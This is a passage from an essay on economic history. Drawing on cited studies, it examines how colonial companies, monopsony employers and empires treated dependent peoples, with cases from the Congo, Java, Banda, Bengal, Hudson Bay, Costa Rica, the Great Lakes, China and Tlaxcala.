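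The companies needed the village's labour, but this gave very little protection to any one man in it, even though workers were so scarce. A village of 100 men who each deliver 4 kilograms a fortnight produces 400 kilograms. If an agent has one of them killed, and fear makes the other 99 deliver just over one percent more, the agent ends up with more rubber.

The companies also did not need the villagers' labour for long. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, which should have given them reason to be patient, but the wild vines were nearly exhausted by 1905 and plantations in Asia were about to enter the market. Once the rubber ran out, the villagers' work would be worth nothing to the companies, so they had little reason to care whether anyone was tending the fields. Famine and disease followed. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the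 population, died across the Congo between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had taken a census, so the figure is very uncertain, and it covers far more than the two concessions.

Lowes and Montero measured the lasting damage by using household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare villages just inside the old concessions with villages just outside. The borders mostly followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the companies could hardly have picked the better villages. People inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, compared with an average of about five. They scored about a quarter lower on an index of household possessions, and women and children were shorter for their age. To check whether river basins differ from their surroundings for other reasons, Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison on the Congo's other major basins, and most showed smaller effects.

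The companies had also replaced or killed chiefs who would not enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of one concession, about the villages their families came from. Villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief, and their chiefs did less to maintain roads and schools. People from those villages were also more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another.

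The villages outside the concessions were under Leopold's rule too, and some people probably fled to them. As in Peru, the comparison doesn't measure the harm done by the whole colonial system. In this case, though, there is little doubt that the system harmed the people who lived through it.

### Sugar in Java

In 1830 the Dutch began forcing Javanese villages to grow crops for export under the Cultivation System. Sugar was central, and villages around each factory had to plant cane on part of their land and supply labour. Like the Congolese villages, they could not refuse, but the long-run results were very different.

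*The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017) compares places near the old factories with nearby sites that would have suited a factory equally well but never got one. The places near factories are richer today, with more industry, better infrastructure and more schooling. The paper also compares villages just inside the area that had to supply a factory with villages just outside it. The villages inside, which had to grow cane, have more schools and considerably higher levels of education, and had them historically as well. They also have more village-owned land.

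The most likely explanation is how sugar is produced. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so the Dutch had to build factories among the fields and connect them with roads. Later businesses could use those roads, and people who had settled around a factory stayed there. Rubber companies in the Congo could send their product down a river without building anything that lasted. Dutch investments could outlast Dutch rule even if the Dutch treated their workers no better than the rubber companies did.

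None of this makes the system good for the people who worked in it. In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken denies that the paper presents Dutch colonial rule as "a net good for the people of the time". The study couldn't have shown that, because both groups of villages were under Dutch rule. Suppose a village's income would have been 100 without Dutch rule, that colonial rule cut it to 60, and that a nearby factory raised it to 70. A researcher who compared it with a colonial village that had no factory would correctly report that the factory made people about 17 percent richer, but they would still be 30 percent poorer than without the Dutch. The true income without Dutch rule might be higher or lower than in this invented example, but a comparison within Java can't reveal it.

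The benefits also went mostly to people other than those who were harmed. Famine struck parts of central Java in the late 1840s, and critics at the time blamed forced cultivation for taking land and labour away from rice. A man who hauled cane in 1840 got nothing from the school his great-grandchildren attended. Other places may also have lost some of the prosperity that areas near the factories gained, if businesses and ambitious families moved closer to the roads.

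### What being needed was worth

A people seems more likely to survive when the stronger side needs its labour than when it wants its land. In the part of Peru that Dell studied, after more than two centuries of the labour draft, roughly two thirds of households still spoke mainly an Indigenous language at home in 2001. The same is true of few peoples whose land settlers wanted. But the need for labour doesn't explain all of the difference, because conquerors chose forced labour where they found dense farming populations, which were more likely to survive anyway.

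A master's need for labour gives workers the least protection when he can replace those who die. Slave ships landed about a million Africans in Jamaica, yet only some 310,000 enslaved people were living there in 1834. Slave ships landed about 400,000 in what became the United States, where almost 4 million people lived in slavery by 1860. Sugar work and tropical disease explain much of the difference, but while the slave trade continued, Jamaican planters could also buy replacements for the people they worked to death.

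Workers whose labour was needed had leverage mainly because they could run away. That risk gave Russian landlords and the overseers of Andean villages some reason to hold back. A parish census of 1689 covers 29 of the districts near the mita boundary. In the districts outside the mita area, 52.5 percent of people had ancestors whom the Spaniards had assigned to a different district, compared with 35 percent in the districts inside. But a man who fled the draft gave up his land and his community, and often ended up on a hacienda, where someone else controlled his labour.

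The mines at Potosí needed both conscripts and free labourers, but only the free labourers could quit. The two groups worked alongside each other, and some conscripts stayed on as free labourers when their turn was over. Carpio and Guerrero cite an estimate that a conscript earned between a third and a half of a free worker's wage.

Workers who couldn't leave could sometimes strike when their labour was most needed. Just after Christmas 1831, with the sugar harvest due, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans refused to go back to work without wages. The strike turned into a revolt, troops crushed it, and the courts had more than 300 people executed. The revolt helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery two years later, but the law compensated the owners and made most of the people it freed keep working for them, largely unpaid, for several more years.

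## Monopoly companies and those who depend on them

The rubber companies in the Congo kept villagers at work with armed sentries. A company can also get good terms without sentries if the people it deals with have nobody else to turn to. A monopoly is a market with a single seller, and a monopsony is one with a single dominant buyer. Employers buy labour, so a town with one large employer is close to a monopsony.

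### What a lone employer pays

Suppose a mill is the only employer in a valley, and each worker adds $30 a day to its revenue. Some people in the valley have good gardens or live far away, so they need more pay to come. One person will work for $11 a day, two will come if the wage is $12, and each further dollar brings one more. The mill has to pay everyone the same wage.

| Workers | Daily wage | Wage bill | Revenue | Profit |
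|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $19 | $171 | $270 | $99 |
| 10 | $20 | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| 11 | $21 | $231 | $330 | $99 |
| 20 | $30 | $600 | $600 | $0 |

The mill stops hiring at ten workers. An eleventh would earn $21, but the other ten would each get a dollar more, so hiring that person would cost $31 and bring in $30. The mill therefore pays $20 to people who each bring in $30. If many mills competed for workers, they would bid the wage up to $30, and 20 people would have jobs. The owner can pay the lower wage without threatening anyone, or even knowing that it is low.

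Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure an employer's power by how readily its workers leave. Their measure is an elasticity, $\eta$, which is roughly the percentage of its workforce that a firm would lose by cutting pay one percent while other firms changed nothing. If the firm maximises profit and can attract workers only through pay, its best wage is

$$w = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta} \times \text{what one more worker adds.}$$

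In the valley, the mill would lose two of its ten workers if it cut pay by 10 percent, so the elasticity is 2 and the wage is $20, two thirds of $30. With an elasticity of 9, the wage would be $27. Elasticity can be low even where there are many employers, because people may not hear about other jobs or may have strong reasons to prefer the one they have.

A legal minimum wage of $25 would raise both pay and employment in this valley. Fifteen people are willing to work for $25, and the mill could no longer hold down everyone's pay by hiring fewer people. Each worker would cost the mill $25 and add $30, so the mill would hire all fifteen. A minimum above $30 would close the mill, because each worker would cost more than they add.

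### Nutmeg in the Banda Islands

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, had a monopoly on Dutch trade in Asia and a charter that let it sign treaties, build forts and wage war. It wanted to be the only buyer of nutmeg and mace at their source so that it could be the only seller in Europe. According to Het Scheepvaartmuseum, the Dutch maritime museum, both spices grew only in the Banda Islands, a small archipelago in what is now Indonesia, until the mid-eighteenth century. The Bandanese therefore had a monopoly of their own, and they could choose among buyers. Javanese and Malay traders brought them food their islands did not produce, and English merchants also wanted nutmeg.

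Macmillan's *Merchant Kings* describes how the Company sent thirteen heavily armed ships to secure the spices. They neared the islands in the spring of 1609. The islanders killed the admiral, but the Company forced them into contracts to sell only to it. They went on selling to others, who often offered better goods. The Company called this a breach of contract, and in 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the main island. Of about 15,000 people in the archipelago, perhaps 1,000 survived there. Coen's forces killed, deported or enslaved the others, and many starved.

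Afterwards the Company divided the nutmeg groves into plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who had to sell their whole crop to the Company. Enslaved people from elsewhere did the work. Hsu (2021) explains in *The Perkeniersstelsel* that the Company introduced this system to secure its monopoly. The planters knew so little about nutmeg that the Company had to bring some enslaved Bandanese back to teach them.

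Competition among buyers gave the Bandanese better prices, but it also gave the Company its motive for conquering them. The Bandanese could not take their trees elsewhere, warships could surround their islands, and the Company could replace them, except for their knowledge of the trees. The directors in the Netherlands thought Coen had gone too far but gave him a bonus.

### From trade to taxes in Bengal

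At first, the English East India Company competed with Dutch, French and Asian merchants in Bengal for cotton and silk cloth, which it bought mostly with silver. A weaver who disliked its price could often return the Company's advance payment and sell to someone else. The Company could not easily stop this by force, because the nawabs, who governed Bengal in the name of the Mughal emperor, had much larger armies.

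In 1757 the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey. Clive had plotted with local bankers and with one of the nawab's commanders, whom he then put on the throne. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. The Company could now buy Bengal's cloth with the taxes it collected there instead of with silver.

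The Company also used its power to drive out other buyers. William Bolts, a former employee, wrote in 1772 that its agents forced advances on weavers, flogged those who sold elsewhere, and paid 15 to 40 percent less than the open-market price for cloth. Bolts had a grudge because the Company had deported him, but its later regulations did forbid weavers who had taken its advances from working for anyone else until they had delivered their cloth.

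Olson's settled bandit would have protected his tax base when the rains failed in Bengal in 1769. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the famine that followed killed a third of the population, though some historians now think the toll was much lower. He also reported that the East India Company collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

Adam Smith's explanation, in 1776, was that the Company's employees wanted to make a fortune and go home, and would lose nothing if an earthquake swallowed the country after they left. He added that the Company's interests as ruler and merchant conflicted, because a ruler gains when his subjects sell their goods at high prices, while a merchant buying those goods gains when prices are low. Although the Company might be permanent, the people who made its decisions were not, so it behaved more like one of Olson's short-lived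 rulers.

### Furs around Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company, which received its English charter in 1670, wanted beaver pelts for the hat trade. Cree, Assiniboine and Ojibwa hunters trapped the animals, and Native traders brought the pelts to the Company's posts on the coast. York Factory, the largest post, drew pelts from an area of nearly a million square kilometres.

*Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) argues that neither the Hudson's Bay Company nor the Native hunters who supplied its furs could coerce the other. The Company had few men, did not want the land, and lost furs whenever there was a war. The hunters wanted its guns, kettles and cloth, but at least three quarters of their work still went into feeding and supplying themselves, so they could refuse goods they thought badly made. The Company adopted the slogan "To please the Indians" and improved its goods,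 but for a long time it did not pay more for furs.

Carlos and Lewis used the Company's account books to measure what it paid for furs. The Company valued everything in "made beaver", the official price of one prime beaver skin. In 1730 traders brought York Factory furs worth 47,656 made beaver at official prices, and left with goods and gifts worth 33,734. The second figure is 70.8% of the first, so the price index for that year is 70.8. An index below 100 doesn't prove cheating, because the official prices were only a unit of account, but a rise in the index means hunters got more for each pelt.

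In a later account, Carlos and Lewis report that the index at another post, Fort Albany, stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. The London prices they list averaged about 5.3 shillings a pelt in the first ten of those years and about 7.4 in the last nine. So the Company kept the benefit of a 40 percent price rise for most of a decade. In 1732 the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region, and the index jumped to 81. At York Factory the index was also about 70 before the French arrived in the 1730s, and it reached 115 by the early 1750s.

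By then a pelt sold for about 12 shillings in London, so French competition can't account for the whole increase. A third post, Churchill, helps to separate the two causes because it had no French competition. Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, found that fur prices were more stable there. Churchill's furs went to the same London market, and the same directors oversaw all three posts, so neither European demand nor the directors' good will easily explains why the other two raised their prices.

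The higher prices led hunters around Albany and York Factory to catch more beaver, and Carlos and Lewis estimate that the beaver population fell to about half the size that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest. York Factory took in some 35,000 pelts a year in the 1720s but 15,500 in the 1760s. Carlos and Lewis found no sign of overhunting around Churchill. Hunters also spent more of their larger income on alcohol, which had previously been a small part of the trade.

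In 1821 the Company merged with its main rival, the Montreal-based North West Company, and became the only large buyer in the region. English law did little to end this monopsony. In 1849 the Company's court at Red River, in present-day Manitoba, convicted Guillaume Sayer of trading furs illegally. Several hundred armed Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, had gathered outside, and the court released Sayer without punishment. From then on the Company could hardly enforce its monopoly there.

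Until the 1760s, this relationship was close to a partnership. The hunters could refuse the terms, and they probably gained from the trade, although the loss of the beaver makes it hard to be sure that their grandchildren did too.

### Bananas in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American firm, grew bananas in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984 on a concession of about 9 percent of the country. It was the only employer on that land and required its workers to live there. Méndez and Van Patten (2022) found in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* that people on the land had higher living standards than their neighbours, and that the advantage lasted after the company left.

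Méndez and Van Patten compared households close to one stretch of the concession's border. A 1904 decree had redrawn that stretch to settle a dispute over the contract. The new line followed a river and the edges of existing plots, so the land was similar on both sides. The rest of the evidence comes from company reports and censuses. In an earlier draft, *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020) estimated that households inside the border were 29 percent less likely to be poor in 1973, and that about half of the gap had closed by 2011. Méndez and Van Patten's (2022) *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* reports income per head 9.6 percent higher inside. When they moved the border a few kilometres in either direction on the map and repeated the comparison, the difference disappeared.

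The company had built hospitals, piped water and schools, and from 1947 to 1963 it spent 23 percent more per pupil than the government did. According to its reports, it did this to retain workers. In one division in the early 1920s, labourers stayed for less than two months on average. Coffee growers paid well at harvest time, so banana workers saved a little and left. The 1925 annual report recommended better camps, gardens and schools for married men's families, since the company had to "take an interest in our people" if it wanted to keep them.

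Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten also checked whether the company's land did better where workers had better alternatives, which they measured by how suitable the surrounding districts were for coffee. A one-point improvement on this measure was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of being poor in 2000 and 2011. They call this calculation "heroic", and it is the weaker part of the evidence, since places near coffee country may have prospered for other reasons. In their model of the economy, the company raised welfare in Costa Rica by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile.

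The comparison across the border comes closer to a no-interaction baseline than those in Java and the Congo, because the neighbours lived in an independent country instead of under the same colonial ruler. But the company still affected them, since it accounted for 58 percent of Costa Rica's exports in 1950. The household data start in 1973, so they provide little evidence about the first generation of workers.

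An employer that wants to keep its workers can also make it harder for them to leave, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theory of coercion predicts. In Costa Rica, coffee planters needed labour at harvest time and had political influence, and parties competed for banana workers' votes. In Colombia, by contrast, the company had the army's help. Soldiers stopped plantation workers from forming unions or leaving, and in December 1928 they shot strikers in the town of Ciénaga. The general in command admitted to 47 deaths, but other estimates exceed a thousand. Ciénaga is now among the poorest cities in Colombia. The comparison with Costa Rica is rough, but the same company, headquartered in Boston, operated in both countries.

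Even in Costa Rica, not everyone could leave on the same terms. When the company moved to the Pacific coast in the 1930s, the government barred it from employing Black workers there. Many Caribbean workers, whose families had come from Jamaica, lost their jobs and were not allowed to follow them to the Pacific.

### How far employers hold down wages today

A modern employer generally can't stop its workers from leaving, but it may still have the kind of power the mill had. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, used records from American factories to estimate how much revenue an additional worker adds, and compared this with the wage. On average, the added revenue was 1.53 times the wage, so a worker received about 65 cents of each dollar they added. For manufacturing as a whole, the gap narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has widened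 sharply since.

Caldwell and colleagues reviewed the research and found that most estimates of the elasticity lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. By the formula, these estimates imply that workers are paid between 50 and 80 percent of what they add, with a median of about two thirds, close to the factory figure. One group of studies directly concerns the value of having another place to work. When the ride-hailing company Uber offered some of its drivers higher earnings for a week, those who could also drive for its competitor Lyft responded considerably more.

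The agreement between these figures is only partly reassuring, because estimates vary with the method used. Studies that follow a change in one employer's wages give an average elasticity of 1.4, while studies that follow a change in demand for its products give more than 4. The first implies that workers get 58 percent of what they add, and the second over 80 percent. Some individual results make no sense in the formula. When American hospitals for veterans had to raise nurses' pay, the elasticity was about 0.1, which would mean that nurses earned an eleventh of what they added. But a public hospital isn't trying to maximise profit, and the study covered only a short period. At a large warehouse company the estimate was about 17, which would mean that workers got nearly all of what they added.

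The factory estimates have a different weakness, in that nobody can observe what one more worker would add. Economists infer it from a model of how each plant turns labour, machines and materials into output, and Caldwell and colleagues warn that the results can change a good deal with the model's assumptions. Wages also leave out benefits such as United Fruit's schools and hospitals, which may be part of how a powerful employer compensates its workers.

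Minimum wages offer a test of the mill example, which implies that a higher legal wage should close much of the gap. Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, examined firms in Germany after it introduced a high national minimum in 2015. The measured gap shrank by at most a quarter of the predicted amount, and perhaps not at all. They conclude that either most of the gap comes from something other than monopsony, economists measure it badly, the minimum wage caused labour shortages, or the standard model is incomplete.

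Popp, an economist at Germany's Institute for Employment Research, found more support for the theory. Minimum wages for particular industries reduced employment where many firms competed for workers and increased it where a few firms dominated, as in the valley. So employers with few rivals probably do hold down wages, but the estimate of 35 cents in the dollar is uncertain.

### Who keeps the other buyers in business

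A simple hypothesis is that a dominant company treats people well if they can go elsewhere and badly if they can't, whatever its managers feel about them. The price rises at Albany and York Factory support it, and so do United Fruit's schools. Staff at both companies had spoken of pleasing or caring for the people they dealt with, but they spent more when those people could go elsewhere. Good will may have affected how individual managers behaved, but it doesn't explain why the same company behaved differently in different places.

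People in Banda and Bengal had other buyers until the companies shut those buyers out by force. Rivals protect the weaker side only if shutting them out would cost the company at least as much as outbidding them. Coen could exclude them more cheaply with a fleet, and the English company could once it governed Bengal. The Hudson's Bay Company had no army that could have expelled the French from the interior, and United Fruit would have had to defeat Costa Rica's coffee planters.

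Companies can also close off alternatives peacefully. Several American technology firms kept pay down by agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other firms end these agreements. California goes further and refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid people to leave for a competitor. Law can therefore protect the ability to leave, and a minimum wage can help those who have nowhere better to go. ICLE, a think tank that is often sceptical of antitrust regulation, argues that competition law is hard to use against employers' power because the evidence on the extent of that power is mixed and often indirect. That is a fair objection to suing an employer on the basis of a disputed wage estimate, but it has less force against an explicit agreement not to compete.

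A modern monopolist is therefore a poor model of a conqueror. A worker who turns down the mill's $20 can go home to the garden, but a Bandanese who turned down the Dutch East India Company's price faced soldiers. The difference exists because a government stronger than the mill owner can fine him, break up his firm or send him to prison. Coen had superiors too, but they had given his company the right to wage war, and the islanders had no way to hold them to account. The British Parliament could also always overrule the British East India Company. It began to regulate the company in 1773, after the company had asked for a loan to avoid bankruptcy, and took away its last trading monopoly in 1833, but Bengalis could not vote for members of Parliament.

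In June 1954 the United States helped to overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, which had expropriated unused land from United Fruit. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying influenced this decision and how much Washington's fear of communism did. Within days of the Guatemalan president's resignation, the Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company agreed to give up part of its business to a competitor. The suit protected American importers and shoppers, but the Guatemalan farmers who had received the company's land lost most of it.

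## Partnership between unequal peoples

The hunters who supplied the Hudson's Bay Company could refuse its terms, but the Company was a business with a few posts on a cold coast. A people dealing with an empire finds that freedom harder to win and keep. Three of the most promising cases are the French alliance around the Great Lakes, the Chinese tributary order, and Tlaxcala, the city-state that joined Cortés against the Aztecs. The fur trade suggests that a partnership lasts as long as the stronger side needs the weaker one, or has a rival the weaker one could turn to, and these cases can be used to test that rule.

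### The French around the Great Lakes

In the mid-seventeenth century, Iroquois attacks drove many peoples into the country west of Lake Huron. The region, which the French called the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country, stretched from the Great Lakes to the Mississippi and the Ohio. In *The Middle Ground*, White (1991) calls these refugees Algonquians, after the languages most of them spoke, and describes how they and the French built customs that belonged to neither side alone.

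The French wanted furs and, increasingly, allies against the British, while the villagers wanted guns, cloth and help against the Iroquois. Since neither could compel the other, each tried to justify what it wanted by appealing to what it thought the other valued. They were often wrong about those values, but a mistaken idea could still work if both sides accepted it. The villagers called the French governor Onontio and addressed him as their father. The French thought of a father as someone who gave orders, but Algonquians expected a good father to give presents and settle quarrels, so a governor had to do these things if he wanted his "children" to fight for him.

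Killings tested these customs most. French law required a murderer's death, while Algonquians let someone who had killed an ally "cover the dead" with gifts to the victim's family. In 1683 the French officer Daniel Greysolon Dulhut had two men shot for the murder of two French traders. More than two were guilty, but he executed one man for each dead Frenchman, which at least resembled how Algonquians avenged killings by enemies. The next day he gave a feast to console his allies. In later cases the village often handed over the killer, and the French pardoned him.

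White argues that the French had the most influence when they gave goods freely and made peace between villages, and that they lost influence when they used force. Officials newly arrived from France hated the gift-giving and mediation. One of them, Louis-Antoine de Bougainville, complained of the "eternal little detail" involved.

The historian Gilles Havard thinks the French were in charge and used mediation to manipulate their allies. White replies that the forms of mediation were largely Native, and that the Potawatomi were mediating before the French and competed with them. White seems right about who shaped the customs, but Havard has a point about how the French could use them. In 1730 the French and their allies killed hundreds of Meskwaki, or Fox, who had resisted the alliance. The historian James Merrell found that misunderstanding on the Pennsylvania frontier led only to more distrust.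 White never expected the process to succeed everywhere. His conditions for it include mutual need and a rough balance of power.

The second condition weakens the Great Lakes as an example of partnership between very unequal peoples. France had more than 20 million inhabitants, but only about 70,000 colonists lived in Canada at the end of French rule, nearly all of them in the St Lawrence valley. An army bound for the Great Lakes had to travel for weeks by canoe. France could not easily inflict large losses in the region, so the difference in power there was small.

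The villagers could refuse French terms, but they may not have been better off than if the French had never come. The alliance protected them from the Iroquois, but White describes the Iroquois wars as a product of European expansion, so a refugee with good reason to welcome Onontio's help might still have been worse off than his grandparents.

France ceded the region to Britain in 1763. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, had already cut back the presents and the supply of gunpowder, since he no longer had to compete with the French. That year the Ottawa leader Pontiac and his allies captured eight British forts. Britain recalled Amherst and went back to giving presents and mediating. The customs survived France's departure because the villagers could still make war expensive for Britain.

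These partnerships did not survive the expansion of the United States. In 1791 a Native confederacy killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle, and for two more decades its members could hope for British help. But at the 1814 peace talks, Britain dropped its demand for a Native buffer state. By 1820 Ohio alone had about 580,000 settlers. Over the next thirty years the United States removed most of the peoples living south of the Great Lakes.

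### China and the states around it

For centuries, China was far larger than its East Asian neighbours. In an essay for the Association for Asian Studies, the political scientist David Kang describes a tributary order in which smaller states openly accepted a lower rank than China and, in return, governed themselves. They accepted this rank by having the Chinese emperor formally recognise their kings, which historians call investiture, and by sending envoys with tribute to Beijing, where the envoys also traded news and discussed business. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, count 116 Vietnamese missions between 1368 and 1839, about one every four years.

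Kang's main evidence is that China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan rarely fought one another. He counts only two wars among them from 1368 to 1841. China invaded Vietnam and occupied it from 1407 to 1428, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592. The Japanese general Hideyoshi sent more than 160,000 troops on about 700 ships, and Korea needed six years and the help of more than 100,000 Chinese soldiers to drive them out. These states were therefore capable of fighting on an enormous scale. Yet the Yalu River has divided China from Korea since 1034, and China's border with Vietnam has barely moved since 1079. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, credit the peace to a hierarchy that everyone accepted, and not simply to China's greater strength.

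Kang and colleagues found almost no sign that Vietnam fortified itself against China or sought allies against it. Both would be expected if Vietnam had lived in fear of China. They coded 279 violent incidents in a Vietnamese court history of the years 1365 to 1789. Fewer than a third involved outsiders, and the rest were mostly revolts and struggles for the throne. Their table lists 39 years of interstate war, about 9 percent of the period, although they give 27 in the text. The court history is also slanted. Scholars compiled it in the nineteenth century for a dynasty that had itself sought Chinese investiture, and they may have wanted relations with China to look orderly.

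### Which wars count

Hui (2023), in *'Getting Asia right'*, objects that the peace Kang describes depends on which wars he leaves out. Kang lists six major wars but counts two. He excludes the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea and the conquest of Xinjiang because he classes the Manchus and Mongols as nomads. Yet he treats the Manchus as Chinese once they rule China as the Qing dynasty. Hui also notes that the list omits a Qing campaign in Vietnam that began in 1788 and ended in defeat.

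The two wars that Kang counts took up 29 of 474 years, or 6 percent. Adding the Manchu conquest of China (1618 to 1644) doubles the figure to 12 percent.

Kang claims that peace held among states that shared Chinese culture, and he does not deny the fighting on the northern and western frontier. Peoples who did not share that culture had no such protection. Hui cites "genocidal violence" by the Qing against 600,000 Zunghar Mongols in Xinjiang. This order was gentle to Korea but murderous to the Zunghars, so it is only partly an example of how the strong treat the weak.

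Counting wars also misses surrender under threat. In 1540 the Ming dynasty massed about 100,000 men on the Vietnamese border during a dispute over who should rule Vietnam. One claimant, Mạc Đăng Dung, crawled across the border bareheaded with forty of his officials and gave up some land, and the army withdrew. The Ming demanded people as well as goods from Korea. King T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming faithfully while strengthening the fortifications and storing supplies. In 1637 the Manchus took two Korean princes hostage and forbade Korea to build new defences. Korea kept its own government but could not refuse those terms.

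### Why China left Vietnam alone

The Ming occupation of Vietnam began when China was very strong. In 1400 Hồ Quý Ly, a powerful minister, overthrew the Vietnamese royal house. The Yongle emperor sent a claimant to the throne home with an escort. When Vietnamese troops ambushed it, the emperor sent 215,000 soldiers and annexed the country. Kang and colleagues stress that a member of the royal family had asked China for help, but he had asked only for his throne.

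The Vietnamese rebel leader Lê Lợi made peace after a crushing defeat in 1422, then took up arms again and beat a Chinese army of 100,000 in 1427. The Ming withdrew, and Lê Lợi immediately offered to become a vassal and pay tribute. His offer let the emperor leave without admitting defeat, and China let Vietnam govern itself in exchange for ceremonies and gifts.

In *Harmony and War*, Wang concludes that Song and Ming rulers went on the defensive when they were weak and expanded when they were strong. He rejects the idea that Confucian culture made China peaceful. *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) argues that China likewise ranked above its neighbours only when it had the power to. In 1005, for example, the Song emperor signed a treaty with the Khitan emperor as an equal and promised him silver and silk every year.

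Wang's theory fits the invasion of 1407 and the quieter period after 1449, when the Mongols captured a Ming emperor. It fits the eighteenth century less well. The Qing were then at the height of their power and conquered Xinjiang, yet they left Korea alone. After losing in Vietnam in 1789, they soon recognised the victor as king. So it is too strong to say that China showed restraint only when it was weak.

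The losses involved in conquest explain more than shared culture does. Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, argues that one dynasty after another learned in Vietnam or Korea that the losses from an invasion outweighed the gains. The outcome was different in Yunnan, on Vietnam's northern border, which had an independent kingdom until the Mongols conquered it in 1253. The Ming took Yunnan over, moved in huge numbers of soldiers and migrants, and kept it, since no surviving state could organise resistance like Vietnam's. Shared culture probably still mattered, because it gave both sides an easy way to stop fighting once they wanted to.

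After 1428 Vietnam's relationship with China was close to a partnership, because Vietnam could contest China's terms and got trade and recognition in return for tribute. It is almost impossible to say whether the Vietnamese were better off than they would have been without China, which had ruled the north of their country for most of the thousand years before the tenth century.

China's order did much less to protect Champa, a kingdom on Vietnam's southern border that also paid tribute to China. Vietnam sacked Champa's capital in 1471 and gradually absorbed the kingdom. According to Hui, the Chinese-style bureaucracy that helped Vietnam resist China also helped it conquer Champa.

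### What Tlaxcala got for its alliance

Tlaxcala should have lost its value to Spain when Tenochtitlán fell in 1521, and it had no rival European power to turn to. In the 1560s Tlaxcalan witnesses testified that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils, control of several nearby towns and freedom from tribute. No written agreement survives, and the Tlaxcalans never got the towns.

The Tlaxcalans did better with the king. They sent several delegations of nobles to Spain, and in 1535 Charles V gave the city a coat of arms and promised that the crown would never hand it to a private lord, which kept it out of the encomienda system. Its nobles governed through a council that kept its minutes in their own language, Nahuatl, and the city owed a fairly modest tribute of 8,000 *fanegas* (about 12,000 bushels) of maize a year. Cortés took Huejotzingo, a neighbouring city that had also helped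 the Spaniards, as an encomienda for himself. In 1560 its council complained to the king that tribute was ruining the city, although Huejotzingo, unlike Tlaxcala, had never fought the Spaniards.

Spain also found new uses for its allies. Tlaxcalans fought for Spain in Guatemala in the 1520s and in western Mexico in the 1540s. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on the northern frontier, where Spain had been fighting nomadic peoples for forty years. The viceroy promised them and their descendants the status of minor nobles, their own land, exemption from tribute and the right to ride horses and carry arms.

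At home, the Tlaxcalans were already losing their privileges. Officials drafted them to build the new Spanish city of Puebla and farm the land around it. Royal orders barred Spaniards from taking land in the province, but by 1600 they owned ranches there. Epidemics killed most of the population during the sixteenth century, so each survivor had to pay a larger share of a fixed tribute.

Yet Tlaxcala never lost everything. When a reform of 1786 put it under Puebla, its council protested, and in 1793 the king made it separate again. After independence, Mexico abolished the legal distinctions that the Indigenous council depended on. But Tlaxcala became a federal territory in 1824 and a state in 1857, and it is still a state today.

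The Tlaxcalans could contest their terms in Spanish courts, and sometimes won, but the king had the final say over his own promises, so this was still domination, though with unusual privileges. Some people prospered. In 1553 the council complained that commoners who grew cochineal, a red dye, were getting rich and neglecting their food crops. But because of the epidemics, most Tlaxcalans of that century were probably worse off than if the Spanish had never come, even though the Aztecs had been blockading them and might eventually have conquered them.

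### Whether need and rivalry explain how long it lasts

| Relationship | What the stronger side needed | Whether the weaker side had a rival to turn to | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and the Great Lakes villages | Furs and allies | Britain | France lost Canada. Later the United States wanted the land. |
| China and Vietnam | A quiet southern border | Not until the nineteenth century | France conquered Vietnam. |
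| China and Korea | A buffer against Japan and the steppe | The Manchus, at great risk | Japan forced China out, then annexed Korea. |
| Spain and Tlaxcala | Soldiers, then colonists | No | The privileges eroded, and Mexico absorbed what remained. |

The rule fits the Great Lakes fairly well. It also fits New Zealand, where Māori lost ground after the Treaty of Waitangi once settlers could do without their consent. It fits Vietnam poorly, because Vietnam kept its independence although it had no rival power to help it and little that China needed. The rule also doesn't explain how the two Asian partnerships ended. China still wanted them, and fought France over Vietnam in 1884 and Japan over Korea ten years later, but lost both wars.

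A better rule is that the terms last as long as the stronger side would lose more than it gained by breaking them. It stands to lose more when it needs the weaker side, has rivals or is far away, and when the weaker side can fight back. But a rival can also endanger the weaker side. The Ming defended Korea in the 1590s because Hideyoshi meant to go on to China, and Hui cites an estimate that this cost the treasury about two years' income. The exhausted dynasty could not stop the Manchus, who then subdued Korea as well.

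Tlaxcala's privileges lasted so long partly because the stronger side was divided. Settlers wanted Tlaxcalan land and labour, while the king gained little from letting them have it and had reason to show other peoples that loyalty would be rewarded. Keeping his promise required almost no sacrifice from him, but when it would have required more, as with the building of Puebla, his officials failed to keep it.

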